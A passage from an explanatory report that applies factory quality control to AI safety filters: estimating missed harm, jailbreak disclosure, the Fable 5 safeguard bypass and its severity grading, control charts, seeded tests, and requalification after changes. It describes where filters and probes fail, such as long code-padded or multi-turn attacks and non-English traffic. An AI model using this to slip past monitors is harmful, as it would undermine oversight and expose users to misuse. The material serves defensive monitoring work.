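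The estimate can also be too high if each detector specialises in a different kind of harm, because few items are then caught by more than one detector. Detectors that process the same text seem more likely to miss the same items, which makes the estimate too low, so a company should treat it as a minimum.

### Reports from outside

A company learns of some escapes only when someone outside it reports them. An outside researcher may try an approach that nobody at the company has considered, so her report can reveal harm that all of the company's detectors score low. A seeded test, in which staff put known harmful examples through the filter, covers only what the staff have already thought of.

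The number of reports is a poor measure of the escape rate, however, because it depends on how many people are looking, what they are paid and whether they expect to get into trouble for reporting. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, argue that many researchers keep quiet about the flaws they find because they lack legal protection and have nowhere suitable to send a report, while others tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. Longpre and Appel want a standard report form, legal protection for good-faith research, paid bounties, and a coordination centre that would pass each report to every company affected.

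The last proposal deals with a situation like that of one supplier selling a faulty part to several car makers. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, so the company that receives the report may not have the most users at risk.

A company that receives a report may not act on it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave describes how developers respond to findings from FAR.AI, the nonprofit he leads, which tests models for many developers before release. The developers listen, but they dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timelines for updating safeguards and don't guarantee they will act. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak. In manufacturing, a large customer can refuse the next delivery until the supplier fixes a problem, but a researcher who reports a jailbreak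 has no such leverage.

### What a factory does after an escape

Suppose an airline finds a crack in a bracket that passed inspection. The manufacturer first contains the problem by holding back its remaining stock and warning other customers. It then uses the bracket's lot number to trace the steel, machine and shift that produced it, and to identify other brackets that might have the same flaw. Its engineers look for what caused the crack and why inspection missed it. They correct both problems, then check new brackets to confirm that the corrections worked. How much they do at each step depends on the severity of the flaw. A cracked tray-table bracket may require a letter to customers, while a cracked engine mount may require grounding a fleet.

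An AI company can follow most of this sequence after a harmful exchange gets through. It can suspend the account, search for similar exchanges, retrain the classifier and test the new version. The main difference is that a manufacturer can fix the machine that made the crack, but an AI company can't remove anyone's wish to misuse its model. It can ban that person or train the model to refuse more reliably, but it mostly has to correct its inspection.

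### The bypass of Fable 5's safeguards

Anthropic went through a similar sequence in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners.

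Anthropic went much further than the order by suspending both models for everyone, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Fable 5's users didn't get access back until 1 July. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A manufacturer that can trace a flaw to three lots holds back only those lots, but Anthropic stopped the whole product before it and the government had agreed on what had gone wrong or how serious it was.

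Anthropic considered the bypass minor. It found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else the bypass could have produced. If weaker models could match all ten results from a bypass, up to a quarter of its possible results might still be beyond those models, at 95% confidence. This estimate also assumes that the ten results were a random sample, and a researcher's first few attempts rarely are.

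Tracing is the step the public knows least about. In its post on the redeployment, Anthropic doesn't say whether it searched earlier traffic for other people using the same method. The model had been public for only three days, so such a search would have been fairly small.

The correction was the retrained classifier, which blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time but raises more false alarms. According to Anthropic, the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, so the company accepted more false alarms for programmers to block something it didn't consider dangerous. This looks like a poor trade judged on the bypass alone, but a much better one if the new classifier helped persuade the government to lift the controls, because the suspension had stopped every harmless request as well.

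Verification has to cover more than the technique in the report, because an attacker who finds it blocked will try another. The government's testers at CAISI examined the new safeguards before the model returned. A broader test that FAR.AI published in July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. This is encouraging for Fable 5, but it doesn't show how much the retraining helped, because FAR.AI did not also test the June version.

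### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

The dispute over Amazon's report was largely about severity, and the industry had no agreed way to measure it. After the redeployment, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). An assessor scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
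- how many different offensive tasks it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, it gets CJS-0 and the scoring stops there. An assessor can raise the level but can't lower it. Reasons to raise it include the company having no quick fix or the jailbreak becoming more dangerous in combination with another.

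Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the risk by a fixed factor, because adding points is then the same as multiplying risks, as with decibels. Multiplying seems right here, since a jailbreak that is twice as powerful and twice as easy to use could do four times the damage. The rule against lowering a level is a sensible precaution when the developer grades its own product, but the developer can still score the four questions too low in the first place.

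Severity on this scale depends on what other tools can do, unlike in manufacturing, where a crack of a given size is just as dangerous if a competitor's parts have it too. Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would now be CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

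The moving baseline makes sense for a single decision, since blocking something that is freely available protects nobody. Across an industry, though, it could let one weakly protected model lower the standard for all the others. Once one company releases a model that can find a certain kind of flaw, that capability counts as available, and every later jailbreak that exposes it gets a lower score.

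The scale also leaves out how many people have already used the jailbreak. Discoverability is a partial substitute, but a manufacturer deciding on a recall would want to know how many faulty parts it had shipped. An AI company could get a rough count of the jailbreak's users from its logs.

Anthropic drafted the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and intends to match its response to a jailbreak's severity level. It says it will begin preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and has opened a programme on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne for possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the standard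 scoring system for software vulnerabilities. Gleave complains that developers dismiss reports. A shared scale should make that harder, but mainly if someone outside the company can also apply it.

### Searching past traffic

AI companies can trace escapes more thoroughly than most factories. A manufacturer has to get parts back from customers to reinspect them, and some will be lost or inside finished products. An AI company can run a new detector over every exchange it has stored. Suppose someone reports a jailbreak, and the company builds a detector for it that wrongly flags one harmless exchange in a million. In the worked example, searching a month of traffic would produce about 300 false alarms, which one reviewer could read in 25 hours. The company would also learn how many people had used the jailbreak and what they had asked for.

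Tracing only works on exchanges that the company has kept. Keeping everything for longer would make tracing easier, but it would reduce the privacy of millions of people who have done nothing wrong.

Past traffic is also useful for studying how misuse changes. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It summarised each account's activity and sorted the methods using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. High-risk users differed from the others more in how they orchestrated their attacks than in their technical skill. A filter that judges each request by its sophistication might therefore miss some of the most dangerous users. However, Anthropic found these accounts through its automated safeguards and investigators, so the study leaves out anyone who avoided both.

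The largest difference from a factory is that an AI company can't take back a harmful answer that someone has read, whereas a car maker can recall and replace a faulty brake. The company can only try to affect what happens next by closing the account, watching for the same person elsewhere or, in severe cases, calling the police. Finding the answer a week late may still be soon enough if the user needs months to turn it into a weapon.

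In cybersecurity, the company can sometimes make a harmful answer useless after the model has given it. If the logs show that a model revealed a flaw in someone's software, the company can tell the people who maintain it so they can release a patch. An attacker who hasn't yet used the flaw then can't use it on any machine that has the patch installed. Instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous can't be patched, so late discovery is much less useful in biology.

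## Watching for drift with control charts and seeded tests

A company can search its old traffic to learn what its filter missed, but by then the filter may have been getting worse for weeks. Factories try to notice this kind of change early, mainly with control charts, which plot one measurement over time with limits that show how far it normally varies.

### Common causes and special causes

The American physicist Walter Shewhart devised the control chart in 1924 for Western Electric, which made telephone equipment for the Bell System. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Shewhart, Walter Andrew* (2008), the company had learned around 1920 that repeatedly adjusting a process to correct departures from its average could make the product more variable. It needed a way to tell when to adjust the process.

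Shewhart divided the causes of variation into common causes, which are always present in the process, and special causes, which he called assignable causes and which are unusual disruptions that someone can find and remove. *Chapter 4 Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I*, from an online textbook, illustrates the difference with an eleven-year-old's record of when his school bus arrived. Over 26 mornings it came an average of 18.9 minutes after eight, with a standard deviation of 2.8 minutes. Limits three standard deviations either side of the average are 10.4 and 27.4 minutes. The bus exceeded the upper limit twice, once when its door opener was broken and once when it had a new driver. Ordinary traffic and weather could explain the variation on the other mornings, so investigating a two-minute delay would not have revealed much.

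The standard deviation here comes from the differences between consecutive mornings. The two odd mornings would have inflated a standard deviation calculated from all 26 arrival times, and the wider limits might have hidden them. Factories also remove readings with a known special cause before they set the final limits. They keep a list of the causes they have found and the remedy for each, so an operator knows what to check first when the chart signals.

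Shewhart's *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931) argues that control limits should balance the cost of looking for trouble that doesn't exist against the cost of overlooking trouble that does. Setting a filter's threshold involves the same trade-off. Shewhart chose limits of three standard deviations because experience suggested that they were economical, rather than deriving them from those costs. If the readings follow a bell curve, a stable process produces a false signal about once in 370 readings. For other distributions, the theorem he cites guarantees only that fewer than one reading in nine will fall outside the limits.

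The control limits describe how a process usually performs, which may differ from how well it needs to perform. A filter that catches 76% of harmful exchanges every day is stable, but 76% may still be too low.

### Small changes that last

Shewhart's chart tests each reading separately, so it is slow to show a small, lasting change. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from the same textbook, describes two charts that combine many readings.

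The first is the CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Write *y* for the number of standard deviations by which a reading is above the usual average. The operator keeps two running totals, one for upward shifts and one for downward shifts:

C⁺ = max(0, previous C⁺ + y − k)

C⁻ = max(0, previous C⁻ − y − k)

The chart signals when either total exceeds a limit *h*, often 5. The allowance *k* is usually half the size of the shift the operator wants to catch. While the process is stable, subtracting *k* each time keeps returning the totals to zero. If the process starts running one standard deviation low and *k* is 0.5, C⁻ grows by about 0.5 per reading and typically reaches 5 after about ten readings.

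The second is the EWMA, or exponentially weighted moving average:

z = λx + (1 − λ) × previous z

Here *x* is the latest reading and λ is its weight. With λ = 0.2, today's reading counts for 20% of the average, yesterday's for 16%, and older readings for less and less. The chart signals when *z* differs from the usual average by more than L × σ × √(λ/(2 − λ)), where σ is the standard deviation of single readings and *L* sets the width of the limits. (The limits are a little narrower for the first few readings.)

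Engineers compare charts by their *average run length*, the average number of readings before a signal. It should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | EWMA (λ = 0.2, L = 2.938) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

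The CUSUM chart detects a shift of half a standard deviation about four times faster than the Shewhart chart and gives fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for very large shifts, so factories often run both.

### What a chart of daily flags can detect

The daily number of flagged exchanges is the easiest figure for a safety team to chart, because it requires no labels. In the worked example, the filter flags about 5,086 exchanges a day at a threshold of 3.29. If the flags are independent, the standard deviation of the daily count is the square root of 5,086, or about 71, and the three-sigma limits are roughly 4,872 and 5,300.

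Suppose people find ways of asking for harmful help that lower the average score of harmful exchanges from 4 to 3. Recall falls from 76% to 39%, and escapes rise from 24 a day to 61. Daily flags fall by only about 38, or half a standard deviation. The Shewhart chart would take about 155 days on average to signal, letting through about 5,800 additional harmful exchanges. The CUSUM would take about 38 days, letting through about 1,400 additional ones. Even if the filter stopped catching harmful exchanges altogether, daily flags would drop by only 76, and the Shewhart chart would typically take more than a month to signal.

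Real traffic would make the loss harder to spot, because the number of flags would also depend on weekends, holidays and new products. If harmless traffic grew by 1%, it would add 50 false alarms a day, more than enough to cancel the drop of 38. The team could remove the effect of growth by charting the share of exchanges flagged, but a change in the harmless exchanges themselves would still distort the result. In the example, a rise of only 0.002 standard deviations in harmless scores would hide the loss of nearly half the filter's recall.

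A chart of flags effectively tracks false alarms, and it detects even small increases in them quickly. If the scores of harmless exchanges rose by 0.02 standard deviations, the filter would flag about 370 more exchanges a day, and the chart would almost certainly signal on the first day.

To detect lost recall, the team could chart only the flags that reviewers confirm as harmful. There are about 76 of these a day, with a standard deviation of about 9, so a fall to 39 would nearly always cross the limit on the first day. But reviewers would have to read every flag. If the automated investigator from the earlier example did most of this work, reviewers would have about 119 exchanges left to read each day. The same loss of recall would reduce that number by about 34, or three standard deviations, and a chart of it would typically signal within about two days.

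But confirmed catches would also halve if half as many people tried to misuse the model. To tell whether the filter has weakened or misuse has fallen, the team needs to know how many harmful exchanges reached the filter.

### Test pieces for a filter

Factories solve this problem by adding defects on purpose. In a food factory, a worker regularly attaches a plastic-sealed metal ball of known size to a real pack of food and sends the pack through the metal detector. If the detector fails to reject the pack, the factory holds everything it has made since the last successful test and inspects it again.

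A safety team can run seeded tests on its live filter in the same way. With 1,000 seeded harmful exchanges a day and a recall of 76%, the filter catches about 760 of them. The standard deviation is

√(1,000 × 0.76 × 0.24) = 13.5

With 1,000 seeded exchanges a day, three standard deviations are about 40 exchanges, so a fall of about 4 percentage points in recall crosses the limit. If recall on the seeded exchanges fell to 39%, a chart based on only 30 a day would signal on the first day more than nine times in ten. At 1,000 a day, a CUSUM chart would detect a lasting fall of 1.35 points in about ten days.

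The textbook also describes a way to make the CUSUM more sensitive just after someone adjusts a process. The operator starts both totals at half the limit, so a failed adjustment shows up sooner. For a shift of one standard deviation, this cuts the average run length from 10.4 readings to 6.35 and makes false signals only slightly more common. A company could use this head start whenever it releases a retrained classifier.

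An overall average can still hide a serious failure. Suppose the 1,000 seeded exchanges cover 20 kinds of misuse, with 50 examples of each. If the filter stopped catching any examples of one kind, overall recall would fall by only 3.8 points, just inside the limit. A separate chart for each kind would show the failure at once, but 20 charts together would give a false signal about every two and a half weeks. That rate seems acceptable when the harm is serious, since the team can repeat a doubtful test the same day with new examples.

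These limits assume that the team uses new examples each day. If it reuses the same 1,000 exchanges, an unchanged classifier should give almost identical results every time, so even a few different verdicts suggest that something in the software has changed. An engineer may have installed the wrong version, or a new step may be cutting off long prompts before they reach the classifier. To catch such faults, the seeded exchanges have to take the same path as real traffic, just as the metal ball has to travel down the real conveyor.

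If a test fails, the company can follow the food factory's rule and rescore every exchange since the last successful test. With hourly tests, that would be about 417,000 exchanges in the worked example.

### False threats in airport baggage

Airports have used seeded tests for many years. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it had inserted an image. If it had, she inspects the bag again without the false image. Airports typically do this with 1% to 4% of bags.

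One purpose of seeded tests is to keep screeners alert, because people tend to miss things they rarely see. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports an experiment in which newly trained screeners examined five sets of bags. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners found a larger share of the threats in that set, and the improvement lasted into the fifth, when threats were rare again. Practice may explain part of the lasting improvement, but the result supports mixing in extra threats.

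This matters for the people who review a filter's flags, because only 1.5% of the flags in the worked example are correct. If seeded exchanges made up 2.9% of the reviewers' work, the target share at one European airport, the company would add about 150 a day. Reading them would take less than 13 hours a day, and they would raise the harmful share to more than 4%. Psychologists attribute at least some of the misses to people raising their own threshold for reporting a threat when threats are rare. Seeding may lower that threshold again, so reviewers could also wrongly confirm more harmless exchanges.

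A classifier doesn't get used to finding nothing, so seeding its traffic measures recall without improving it.

Projected images are also used to measure how well screeners detect threats. To test this measure at the European airport, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, compared 728 screeners' results on about 1.2 million projected images over four years with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. A screener whose detection rate on projected images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of finding the item in a covert test. At the average covert-test detection rate of 79%, that would mean a rise to about 85%.

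But screeners detected a higher share of projected images than of the threats in the covert tests, so Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who finds 90% of projected images to find 90% of real threats. Projected images are better for comparing people, or the same people over time, than for estimating how many threats get through. A safety team should probably treat seeded tests the same way. If seeded recall falls, the filter has probably got worse, but a seeded recall of 95% is only weak evidence that it catches 95% of real misuse.

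Judging an individual takes many tests. When screeners found less than 90% of the images, each needed to see roughly 100 before 70% of the variation in their scores reflected real differences in ability. With 150 seeded exchanges a day shared among about 55 full-time reviewers, each reviewer would take around seven weeks to reach 100, and differences in their scores after one week would mostly reflect luck.

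### How seeded tests age

Over the four years, the airport's screeners found a growing share of the projected images. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become better at their jobs or had come to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, so most of the collection could have stayed the same for several years.

Some images are also recognisable because they look fake. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged about a third of the images at one airport to be unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger studied this problem in a simulated screening task and caution in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that artificial-looking images could undermine the method. Seeded prompts could be recognisable too if one team writes them all in the same style, or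 if they come from accounts with no history.

The problem could be worse for a classifier, because its developers train it on known attacks. Suppose that retraining raises the average score of the seeded exchanges from 4 to 5, while real misuse changes so that its average score falls from 4 to 3. The chart would show recall on the seeded exchanges rising from 76% to 96%, while recall on real misuse fell to 39%.

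A fixed set of seeded exchanges can reveal only a change in the filter, even if nobody trains on it. If people start asking for harmful help in new ways, the old examples will score the same as before. The team would have to notice that confirmed catches had fallen while seeded recall stayed the same. This could mean that fewer people were attempting misuse or that more of them were getting past the filter, and only a search of the passed traffic with a different detector could help tell which.

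Buser and colleagues advise airports to slow the ageing by replacing more images when average detection approaches 90%, starting with the easiest. Harder examples lower the recall on the chart even if the filter hasn't changed, so a safety team could run the old and new sets side by side for a few weeks to measure the difference. It could also keep one small set unchanged to detect software faults, and hide another from the people who train the classifier.

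Airports still need covert tests, because projected images test only how well a screener reads an X-ray. A covert test can also show whether staff search a suspicious bag properly. An AI company could do the equivalent by hiring outsiders to attempt misuse through ordinary accounts, without telling the reviewers. This would test both whether the filter flags the misuse and whether anyone acts on the flag.

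### Adjusting the threshold after a bad day

Deming used a funnel to show why people shouldn't correct a stable process after every result. Someone drops marbles through a funnel aimed at a target, and each lands a little way off. If she leaves the funnel alone, the marbles scatter around the target with variance σ². If she moves the funnel after each drop to cancel the last error, Quality America's *tampering effects and diagnosis* explains, the variance doubles. The funnel is now off target by the opposite of the last random error, so the next marble lands at

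new random error − last random error

The two errors are independent, so their variances add up to 2σ².

The same thing would happen if a team reset its threshold every morning to cancel the previous day's random departure from 5,086 flags. The standard deviation of daily flags would rise from 71 to about 101, but this would do little harm. The threshold would typically be only about 0.004 from its original value, and recall would change by about a tenth of a percentage point.

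Larger reactions do more harm. Suppose a company lowers the threshold from 3.29 to 3.09 after a publicised escape, then raises it to 3.49 when users complain, and spends half its time at each of the two new settings. It would average about 6,200 false alarms a day, compared with 5,010 if it had stayed at 3.29, and its average recall would be slightly lower, at 75.7% instead of 76.1%.

Deming, quoted in the Deming Institute's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)*, points out that a stable process can still produce faulty items, and he calls it tampering to change the process in response to one. The invented filter misses 24 harmful exchanges on an ordinary day, so a single miss doesn't show that anything has changed. But his warning doesn't fully apply to jailbreaks, because other people can reuse one that works. A reported jailbreak is a special cause that someone can find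 and remove, even if every chart looks normal. The company should usually fix that weakness without changing the threshold.

Automatic adjustment is riskier. Some factories let software correct a machine when a CUSUM signals, which works if the machine's setting directly controls the quantity on the chart. A threshold directly controls the number of flags, but that number isn't what the company ultimately cares about. Suppose a campaign of misuse adds 10,000 harmful exchanges a day to the worked example, with the same spread of scores as before. Software that held daily flags at 5,086 would raise the threshold to about 4.05, and recall would fall from 76% to 48% during the attack. Under the cost rule, the best threshold would instead be about 1.15 lower than before, because harm is now about 100 times as common. Someone therefore needs to check whether the extra flags are harmless before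 a person or program moves the threshold.

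## When the traffic or the model changes: what requalification must cover

An engineer who has tested an X-ray inspection on thin castings can't assume it will also find flaws in thick ones. When the foundry starts making thick castings, she has to decide which of her results still hold and what to test again. An AI company has to make the same decision when it launches in a new country, rewrites its rules or replaces its model. Control charts may show that something has changed, but the right response depends on what changed.

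### Three kinds of distribution shift

Here *x* is an item and *y* is its label, good or bad. P(x | y) is how common each kind of item is among good items or among bad ones. P(y | x) is the probability that a given item is bad.

- **The base rate changes.** Bad items become more or less common, but P(x | y) stays the same. In a foundry, damp sand might make gas pores ten times as common without changing how they look. An AI model might become famous for its hacking skills, so that ten times as many people ask it for the same kinds of harmful help.
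- **The mix of items changes.** Different items arrive, but P(y | x) stays the same. The foundry switches to thicker castings, in which the same pore leaves a fainter X-ray image. The AI company launches in a new language.
- **The definition of a bad item changes.** The same items arrive, but some now get a different label. The foundry's customer halves the size of the largest pore it will accept. The AI company starts to allow searches for software flaws that it used to block.

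A higher base rate also raises P(y | x) for ambiguous items. If more of the people who ask about a software flaw are attackers, the question is more likely to be harmful, even though the policy is the same. Unlike a higher base rate, a new definition can change how a labeller who knew everything about a particular exchange would label it.

### Correcting the threshold for a new base rate

A new base rate is the easiest change to handle. Recall and the false alarm rate at any given threshold stay the same, and only the best threshold moves. In the worked example, where the average scores of the two groups are 4 apart, the cost rule gives

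new threshold = old threshold − ¼ ln(new odds of harm / old odds of harm)

If harm becomes ten times as common, the best threshold falls by ¼ ln 10, or 0.58.

Suppose a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. If harmful exchanges rise from 100 to 1,000 a day, the best threshold falls from 3.15 to 2.58. A company that stayed at 3.15 would miss 198 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges, compared with 77 at the new threshold. Lowering the threshold raises false alarms from about 8,100 to 50,000 a day, but keeping the old one would make the total loss about 60% higher.

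A company that sets its threshold by a false alarm budget would keep it at 3.29, which now means treating a miss as about 57 times as bad as a false alarm, down from 570.

The correction requires the new base rate. If the old recall *R* and false alarm rate *F* still hold, the company can calculate it from the share of traffic flagged, *q*, without any new labels:

b = (q − F)/(R − F)

In the example, a tenfold rise in harm increases daily flags from about 5,086 to 5,770. But if the scores of harmless traffic rose by just 0.04 standard deviations, they would add about as many flags, and the formula would wrongly indicate a tenfold rise in harm. Reviewing a sample of the flags can distinguish the two causes, because about 13% of the flags will be correct if harm is ten times as common, up from 1.5%.

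### Why the other two changes need new labels

No such formula exists for a change in the mix, because the scores within each group change too, by amounts nobody knows until someone labels examples of the new items. Suppose the filter launches in a language in which harmful exchanges score 3 on average instead of 4. If harmless exchanges in that language also score one point lower, a separate threshold of 2.29 restores the old recall and false alarm rate. If they score the same as in English, that threshold still restores recall but produces 22 times the old false alarm rate. The company can see how harmless exchanges score from its traffic, but it needs labelled examples to learn how harmful ones score. People who disguise their requests also change the mix, and they keep changing it.

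When the policy changes, the classifier gives every exchange the same score as before, but some of the scores are now wrong. Suppose a company bans a kind of request that it used to allow, so 100 more exchanges a day now count as harmful, with an average score of 1. At a threshold of 3.29, the filter catches about one of them, and overall recall falls from 76% to 39%. To catch half of the newly banned exchanges, the company would have to lower the threshold to 1.00 and flag 16% of harmless traffic, so it needs to retrain the classifier. It can reuse its old examples, and labellers only have to reread those that the new rule might affect.

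### Reweighting old examples

A developer who chose her threshold from a calibration set can sometimes allow for a new mix without collecting anything. The guarantees that Schirmer and colleagues use survive a new base rate, because each covers only harmless or only harmful answers, but they fail when the mix changes. Weighted conformal methods deal with this by giving each calibration example a weight:

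w(x) = share of live traffic like x / share of the calibration set like x

To limit false alarms on average, the developer then picks the lowest threshold at which

(weight of flagged examples + w_max) / (weight of all examples + w_max) ≤ ε

Here ε is the target, all the examples are harmless, and w_max is the largest weight the next live exchange could have. If every weight is 1, this is the unweighted rule.

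Suppose a calibration set has 9,900 harmless exchanges in English and 100 in Thai, and Thai grows to 10% of harmless traffic. Each English example now has a weight of 0.91 and each Thai example a weight of 10. At a target of 0.1%, the unweighted rule allowed 9 false alarms. The weighted rule allows none, because the next exchange might be in Thai, and its weight of 10 would use up the whole allowance. If the developer added 1,000 harmless Thai exchanges, every weight would return to 1 and the rule would allow 10 false alarms. For harmless traffic, collecting more examples usually makes more sense than reweighting.

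The method works only if the labels haven't changed, every kind of live exchange already appears in the calibration set, and the developer knows the weights. She can estimate the weights by training a second classifier to tell calibration examples from live ones, but errors in the estimates weaken the guarantee. To limit misses in the same way, she would need to know how common each kind of misuse has become, which is largely what she is trying to find out.

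### What an inspection certificate covers

Inspection engineers write down in advance which changes matter. ENIQ, a European network, developed its rules for nuclear power plants. Its *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) starts with every parameter of the equipment, the defects and the component that might influence the result. Usually only a few have a significant effect, and ENIQ calls these *essential parameters* (*essential variables* in American rules). The engineer sets a range for each, and the qualification is valid only within those ranges.

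The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains the American requirements for ultrasonic inspection procedures in *The Technical Basis Supporting ASME Code, Section XI, Appendix VIII* (2013). A procedure must specify the make and model of the instrument, the frequency and angle of the beam, the maximum scan speed, and the cable's type, maximum length and number of connectors. The rules leave most of these choices to the person writing the procedure, but inspectors must use the same values in the field as in the qualification test.

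The rules differ on what happens when an essential variable changes. According to the Department of Defense handbook, nobody should change the process parameters without a new demonstration of the change's effect. ENIQ is more flexible. A certificate for equipment or a procedure can last indefinitely if nothing changes. After a technical change, an independent qualification body decides whether to extend the certificate, and may accept a written justification or ask for more tests. Purely editorial changes don't need this review, but the plant's operator must be able to trace the new version back to the certified one. ENIQ recommends that inspectors' certificates expire after a fixed period.

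### Essential variables for a safety filter

A similar list for a safety filter might have seven entries, in addition to the threshold itself.

| Inspection variable | Filter variable | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument and software | Classifier version | Retraining, or a new prompt |
| Sensor | Guarded model | A new release |
| Material | Languages | Adding Burmese |
| Thickness and shape | Input length and number of turns | Accepting whole code libraries |
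| Load on the part | Tools | Letting the model run programs |
| Supplier | User group | Selling to security firms |
| Acceptance criteria | Harm policy | Allowing searches for software flaws |

The evidence is clearest for input length. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests placed in very long prompts of mostly computer code. An attention probe, which takes a weighted average over all the tokens, missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones, probably because the harmless code diluted the harmful part. The probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts, so a chart of false alarms would not have shown the problem.

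Another probe, which used only the highest-scoring tokens, caught every long attack but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts, compared with 1.9% of ordinary short ones. The design that Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests missed 3% of long attacks but flagged only 1.2% of harmless long prompts, even though it was also trained only on short prompts. However, it missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 9% of short attacks, so qualification should specify a range for the number of turns as well as for prompt length.

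The same tests show why a new classifier version needs testing on more than ordinary prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the cheaper Flash Lite were both used as classifiers with the same instructions. On short attacks, Flash missed 9% and Flash Lite missed 11%. On long attacks, Flash missed 6% and Flash Lite missed 55%. A company that tested Flash Lite only on short prompts would have thought it nearly as good as Flash.

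Safeguards can also perform worse when the language of the traffic changes. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tested safeguards in seven Southeast Asian languages. Their measure averages precision over all levels of recall, on a scale up to 100. On general prompts, the safeguards scored an average of 5.7 points lower in these languages than in English. The drop was 2.6 points for GPT-4o and 15.5 for one small classifier. A company that replaced the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 with the newer and larger Llama Guard 4 would lose 1.3 points in English but 5.8 in the Southeast Asian languages. These figures cover all possible thresholds, so they don't show how far recall would fall at the threshold a company uses.

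Tasawong and colleagues also found that people disagree about what is harmful. For example, some annotators considered criticism of Thailand's royal family safe and others unsafe. On requests for content that breaks local norms, the safeguards scored about 36 points lower than on general prompts, even in English. Part of that drop may come from the make-up of the test. Disputed prompts counted as safe, which left a smaller share of harmful ones, and precision falls as that share falls.

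In a smaller experiment, an instruction to consider local norms raised one model's score in the regional languages by 7.3 points but lowered GPT-4o's by 1.5. The model that improved had been trained on many texts from the region. A new policy prompt that improves one classifier may therefore make another worse.

A change in users can raise the false alarm rate even if the classifier stays the same. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions that resembled attacks. If such questions grew from 1% to 10% of harmless traffic, and the rest were ordinary coding prompts, the overall false alarm rate would rise from about 0.8% to 1.3%.

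Changing the guarded model matters most when the classifier is a probe, because the same activations may mean something different in the new model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's, so a monitor's rating on one model does not apply to the next.

The case for including tools rests more on reasoning than on measurement, since neither Kramár and colleagues nor Tasawong and colleagues varied the tools. A model that can carry out an attack does more damage than one that can only describe it. Giving a model new tools can therefore make a miss more harmful and justify a lower threshold, even if recall stays the same.

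### Testing only what changed

The practical objection to full requalification is that it could take longer than the model stays in use, since AI companies replace their models every few weeks or months. According to the Department of Defense handbook, testing every combination of variables is too slow and expensive even for metal parts. If each of the filter's seven variables had just three settings, there would be 2,187 combinations, and testing each with 29 harmful examples would take more than 63,000 examples.

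Nuclear engineers save effort by qualifying some inspections less rigorously than others. ENIQ's *Qualification Levels and Approaches* (2025) suggests three levels, based mainly on the risk the component poses and how heavily the plant relies on the inspection to keep the component sound. A weld around a reactor vessel would probably need the highest level, with detailed evidence and tests on realistic flaws. At the lowest level, a short statement based on existing evidence may be enough. ENIQ adds that a component may need a high level if its failure would be disastrous, even when that failure is very unlikely. A bioweapons filter should therefore get the highest level, however rare such misuse is.

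Companies could grade changes in a similar way. The NRC describes how owners of qualified ultrasonic systems have handled new hardware and software, either by testing the system on a smaller set of flaws or by analysing what the new software does differently. For a safety filter, the tiers might be:

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
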